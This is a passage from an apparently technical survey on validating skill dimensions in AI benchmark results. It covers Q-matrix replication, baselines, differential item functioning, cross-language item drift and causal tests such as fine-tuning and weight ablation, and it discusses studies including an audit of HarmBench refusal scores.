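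All these remedies require knowing which models are related. The leaderboard's "base model" field often names another fine-tune, and Jin and colleagues could not identify the original base for 27% of the entries. A merged model can belong to several families at once. The lineage of closed models is often secret. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions they both missed, but knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

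## How to test whether a recovered dimension is a skill

Resampling whole families can expose a dimension that comes from a single base model, but it can't show that the remaining dimensions are skills. When an analyst labels a column of a Q-matrix "geometry", the label can stand for any of four claims:

- The column helps to predict answers that the analyst held back.
- It reappears when the analyst learns it again from other models or other items.
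- Its name describes what its items require.
- AI models that have the skill solve these items because they have it.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, IRTNet predicts answers to new items better than *SkillEval* does, but refitting it doesn't recover the same dimensions. Similarly, two Q-matrices can fit the answers about equally well but produce different profiles. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) compares Q-matrices drafted by language models with a reference version, using the answers of 536 test-takers. One draft had an 82% overlap with the reference and fitted the answers about equally well under DINA (5,044.9 against 5,045.8, where lower is better). But under G-DINA, the two Q-matrices gave the same profile to only 64% of the test-takers.

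A dimension can also reappear reliably in new data and still be mislabeled. If many AI models are biased toward answering "Yes", a Q-matrix column for that bias will recur in analyses of new models and new Yes/No items. An analyst might call it "navigation" if most of its items involve following directions.

A skill name can fit every item in a Q-matrix column without explaining why some models solve those items. For example, if the column consists of geometry problems that leaked on one web page, experts would agree that every item requires geometry, but the models that solve them may be remembering the answers.

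### A test procedure

A thorough test needs separate data for learning and checking. The analyst first sorts the AI models into three groups, keeping each family together, and splits the items into two sets, keeping near-duplicates together. Here the groups have colours:

| | Practice items | Reserved items |
|---|---|---|
| Red families | Learn a Q-matrix | Estimate each item's requirements, guess and slip |
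| Blue families | Learn another Q-matrix separately | Not used |
| Green families | Estimate skill profiles | Predict the answers and check them |

The red families have to answer the reserved items because a method that uses only responses can't infer anything about an item that no model has attempted. The items are new only to the green families, whose answers aren't used to learn the Q-matrix or choose the number of skills.

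#### Matching the columns

The red and blue Q-matrices have unnamed columns in arbitrary order, so the analyst has to find out which belong together. Suppose each has three columns and there are eight practice items:

| Item | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
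| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next table counts the items on which each pair of columns agrees:

| | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Red 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Red 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Red's three columns can be paired with Blue's three in six ways. Matching Red 1 with Blue 2, Red 2 with Blue 1 and Red 3 with Blue 3 gives 8 + 8 + 6 = 22 agreements out of 24, while the next best pairing gives 14. With 28 skills there would be about 3 × 10^29 pairings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

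Red 3 and Blue 3 agree on six of eight items, but two columns with three randomly placed ones each would agree at least that well 29% of the time. Matching also favours high agreement because it picks the best pairing of columns. To measure how much agreement chance produces, the analyst should shuffle the items in the blue Q-matrix many times and match the columns again after each shuffle. In this example, only the first two red columns have clearly reappeared.

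If the two Q-matrices come from different items, they have no rows in common, so the analyst has to match columns by comparing the same models' skill levels. Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared their expert-supervised mathematics profiles this way. Of the 19 abilities with enough items, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. General strength in mathematics could also produce these correlations. To support separate skills, the analyst would need to find that models' algebra levels on one benchmark correlate more strongly with their algebra levels on another than with their geometry levels there.

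#### Baselines and names

The predictions for the green families need to be compared with those of two other models. The first has a single ability and a separate difficulty and discrimination for each item, estimated from the same red answers. For the second, the analyst swaps Q-matrix rows between items of similar difficulty from the same benchmark, then refits everything else. This shuffled model can still predict well, just as Hardy and colleagues' structures kept part of their advantage with shuffled benchmark labels, so only the improvement over the shuffled model is evidence for the particular grouping of items.

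The analyst can test a dimension's name by writing it after reading the practice items and giving it to someone who has seen neither the items nor the Q-matrix. That person judges which reserved items require the named skill. Someone guessing would get at least 16 of 20 judgments right less than 1% of the time.

#### Training one skill

The last step is to train some models in one skill, using problems from outside the benchmark, and see which answers change. A Q-matrix makes precise predictions about this. With a guess of 0.2 and a slip of 0.1, training that successfully adds skill A should change the chance of a right answer as follows:

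| Item requires | Model that had only B | Model that had neither skill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

The items that require both skills make this test demanding, because they should become easier only for models that already had skill B. If the training had only taught the models to format their answers correctly, scores would probably improve on all three kinds of item. A second set of copies, trained for as long on unrelated material, would show how much any training changes the results.

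### Is the general factor just model size?

Two studies have carried out parts of this procedure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns asked whether the general factor in benchmark results is a capability or a stand-in for the number of parameters. Across 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average rank correlation between scores on 19 BBH subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he controlled for model size.

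An ordinary exploratory analysis with five factors produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which each capability depends partly on size:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

He also transformed the scores so that accuracy rises with capabilities along an S-shaped curve, from the level of random guessing to near 100%. In this version, no factor dominated. The three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

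In Kearns's analysis, the dominant factor disappeared because of the S-shaped curve, not because he accounted for model size. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as they did with size included. His results therefore don't support his conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size. A correlation with size also wouldn't make a general ability an illusion, since larger models may be better at most things.

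The measures of fit were also divided. BIC and the similar criterion AIC favoured including size, while measures of absolute fit favoured leaving it out.

For the prediction test, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to learn how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components (the directions along which scores vary most) and 3.56 for model size alone. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and one subtask, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

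A model's results on other subtasks still predict its score on a new one much better than its size does. The test doesn't show whether the factors would reappear in new model families, because Kearns split the data by subtask and score, not by family. He named the factors after seeing which subtasks loaded on them. One factor, for instance, combines tasks that involve tracking changes over several steps. He presents the analysis as exploratory and makes no causal claim.

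### An audit of "harmful refusal"

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) started with a proposed skill and tested whether the responses supported it. Harmful refusal is a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests or requests that break its developer's rules. Four of the five datasets in HELM's safety suite seemed to measure it. Three of them had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too few failures to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

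The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had rated each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it the best possible score.

They hid 20% of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. Log-loss measures how badly a model predicts the hidden responses, so lower is better:

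| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Two to ten exploratory dimensions, two-parameter | 0.282–0.287 |
| One ability per item type, Rasch | 0.263 |
| One ability per item type, two-parameter | 0.258 |
| One ability per content area (seven), two-parameter | 0.255 |

The exploratory models did better than the single-ability model, but no number of dimensions was clearly best. The confirmatory models in the last three rows predicted best. Stewart and colleagues prefer the model with three item types because it predicts almost as well as the one with seven content areas and has fewer parameters.

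The two-parameter model with one ability is a poor baseline. It includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its much worse result suggests a problem with the estimation. Compared with the best one-ability model, which is a fairer baseline, separating the three item types lowers the log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258 and so raises the typical probability given to the actual response by about 7%. Separating the types did better in all five splits.

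Much of this gain seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests in context, while ability on copyright items correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it, which has little to do with recognising danger. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in all five splits, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. They take this as evidence of some remaining structure, not proof of two separate attributes.

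The best-supported result is that a HarmBench score doesn't measure a single tendency to refuse. The audit split the data by response, so the same models and items appear on both sides of the split. It therefore tests how well the dimensions predict held-out responses, not whether they reappear in new families. The three groups also came from HarmBench's own labels.

### Items that behave differently for equally able groups

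If passing an item depended only on refusal ability, two equally able models would have the same chance of passing it, whichever company made them. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if that chance differs between equally able models from different groups. A group can score lower overall without any item showing DIF.

Suppose an analyst sorts two developers' models by ability and gets these results on one item:

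| | Developer P, right | Developer P, wrong | Developer R, right | Developer R, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Weak models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the comparisons within each row. Here it gives (9 × 4/20 + 5 × 8/20) / (1 × 6/20 + 5 × 2/20) = 4.75, so the odds of a right answer are nearly five times as high for P's models as for equally able models from R. The item may require a second skill in which P's models are better, but a leaked answer or a quirk of the model family could have the same effect.

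Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They found DIF in 13 items when they matched the models on a single refusal score, but in only one when they matched them separately on each item type. This drop would be expected if the single score had mixed several tendencies. But the separate scores come from the items being tested, so matching on them can also hide real differences between the developers. Models from the same company are also related to each other, which may have inflated the original count of 13. A comparison of closed with open-weight models found no DIF, although their average pass rates were 78% and 51%.

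#### The same items in other languages

Translation is a harder test of whether an item keeps its properties. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM's mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on Global MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups compared are language versions of a benchmark, and the same models answer each version.

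Models do worse in some languages overall, and the analysis has to separate this from changes in the difficulty of particular items. Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's Rasch scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then checked whether the other items were harder or easier than in English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difference. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance. The significance test doesn't account for some models being related, so these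 shares may be too high.

Item discrimination was even less stable between languages than difficulty. Rankings of items by discrimination correlated at about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 for rankings by difficulty. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this, because estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language.

Dhar and colleagues didn't estimate a Q-matrix, and a harder item doesn't necessarily require different skills. But a long word problem in Swahili may test reading in models for which the English version tests only arithmetic. An analyst who wants to use an English Q-matrix for another language should therefore re-estimate it from answers in that language and match the columns of the two matrices.

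### Changing a skill on purpose

Researchers have planted known skills mostly in simulated data. Liu and colleagues, for instance, generated answers from skill profiles they had chosen. This shows whether an algorithm can recover skills when the answers follow its assumptions, but not whether real AI models' answers follow them.

A planted-skill benchmark for real models could use material absent from every model's training data, such as the rules of an invented notation. With three invented skills, researchers could train eight copies of each base model, one for every possible profile. Fifty base models would give 400 rows of responses with known profiles. Comparing the eight copies with one another would largely cancel out the quirks they share from their base model.

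#### Fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is the closest existing test of a dimension learned from results. Fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's own prompts raised their IFEval scores and slightly improved mathematics in two of them. None of their 16 scores on the other four benchmarks, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, changed by more than four points.

This is good evidence that training can change IFEval scores without changing most others, but weaker evidence about instruction following in general. Jin and colleagues also count the mathematics gains as support for their theory, in which instruction following helps with mathematics. A theory that allows one skill to affect another needs to predict the size of that effect beforehand, or almost any result would fit it.

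#### Removing parts of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, disabled abilities instead of training them. They chose ten, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and contextual recall (remembering details from a passage), and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight in a model, they estimated how much removing it would affect performance on these questions:

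importance = |gradient × weight|

The gradient shows how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the weight. For each ability, they set the most important 1.024% of the weights in the feed-forward layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The impact score is the share of above-chance performance that the damage removed:

impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

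Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.3% on GSM8K, 74.2% without its "quantitative reasoning" weights, and 73.5% without its "contextual recall" weights. These are relative drops of about 4% and 5%. Removing the weights for factual knowledge or for relationships between entities lowered the score most. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, likewise depended more on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction. Removing some sets of weights raised LogiQA scores by one or two points.

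This could mean that benchmarks require different abilities from those their names suggest, or that the weights don't isolate the abilities. The questions seem sound, since ten experts picked the intended ability for 92.2% of a sample. But a weight that matters for quantitative questions may also matter for reading any question. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent tree structures, points out that the effects of such interventions can reflect correlated structure inside the model rather than a unique cause.

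Kim, Shim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Qwen and a Mistral model. They reported an average similarity of 0.64 between the models' ability profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpreted values above 0.5 as broad agreement. But under their published formula, two profiles of random numbers between 0 and 1 would usually score above 0.8, so a score of 0.64 is not evidence that the same abilities matter in different models.

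All these experiments changed abilities that researchers had defined in advance or found in whole-benchmark scores. No one seems to have published a causal test of a Q-matrix learned from AI models' responses.

### Does a useful profile need causes?

The missing causal evidence matters most under the definition of validity that Stewart and colleagues adopt from the psychologist Denny Borsboom: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Their audit examined whether a single attribute exists but did not examine whether it causes differences in the results.

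Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this standard is too strict for language models. He says it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that studies of models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as addition. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and to observable results. A reasoning score would be valid if it related to logic puzzles, planning tasks and memory in the ways a theory of reasoning predicts. Talking about capabilities is then justified if it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

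This is a reasonable standard for someone choosing between AI models. A buyer with geometry problems to solve needs a profile that predicts success on them, whatever produces that success. The standard is also strict enough to reject the "geometry" column in the leaked web page example, once someone compares that column with results on fresh geometry problems.

A developer who wants to improve a weak model needs more than accurate prediction. A column may predict geometry results accurately because the models that do well on it had more training of every kind. Buying more geometry problems to train on would then be a mistake, and the developer can find this out only through an experiment that changes the training.
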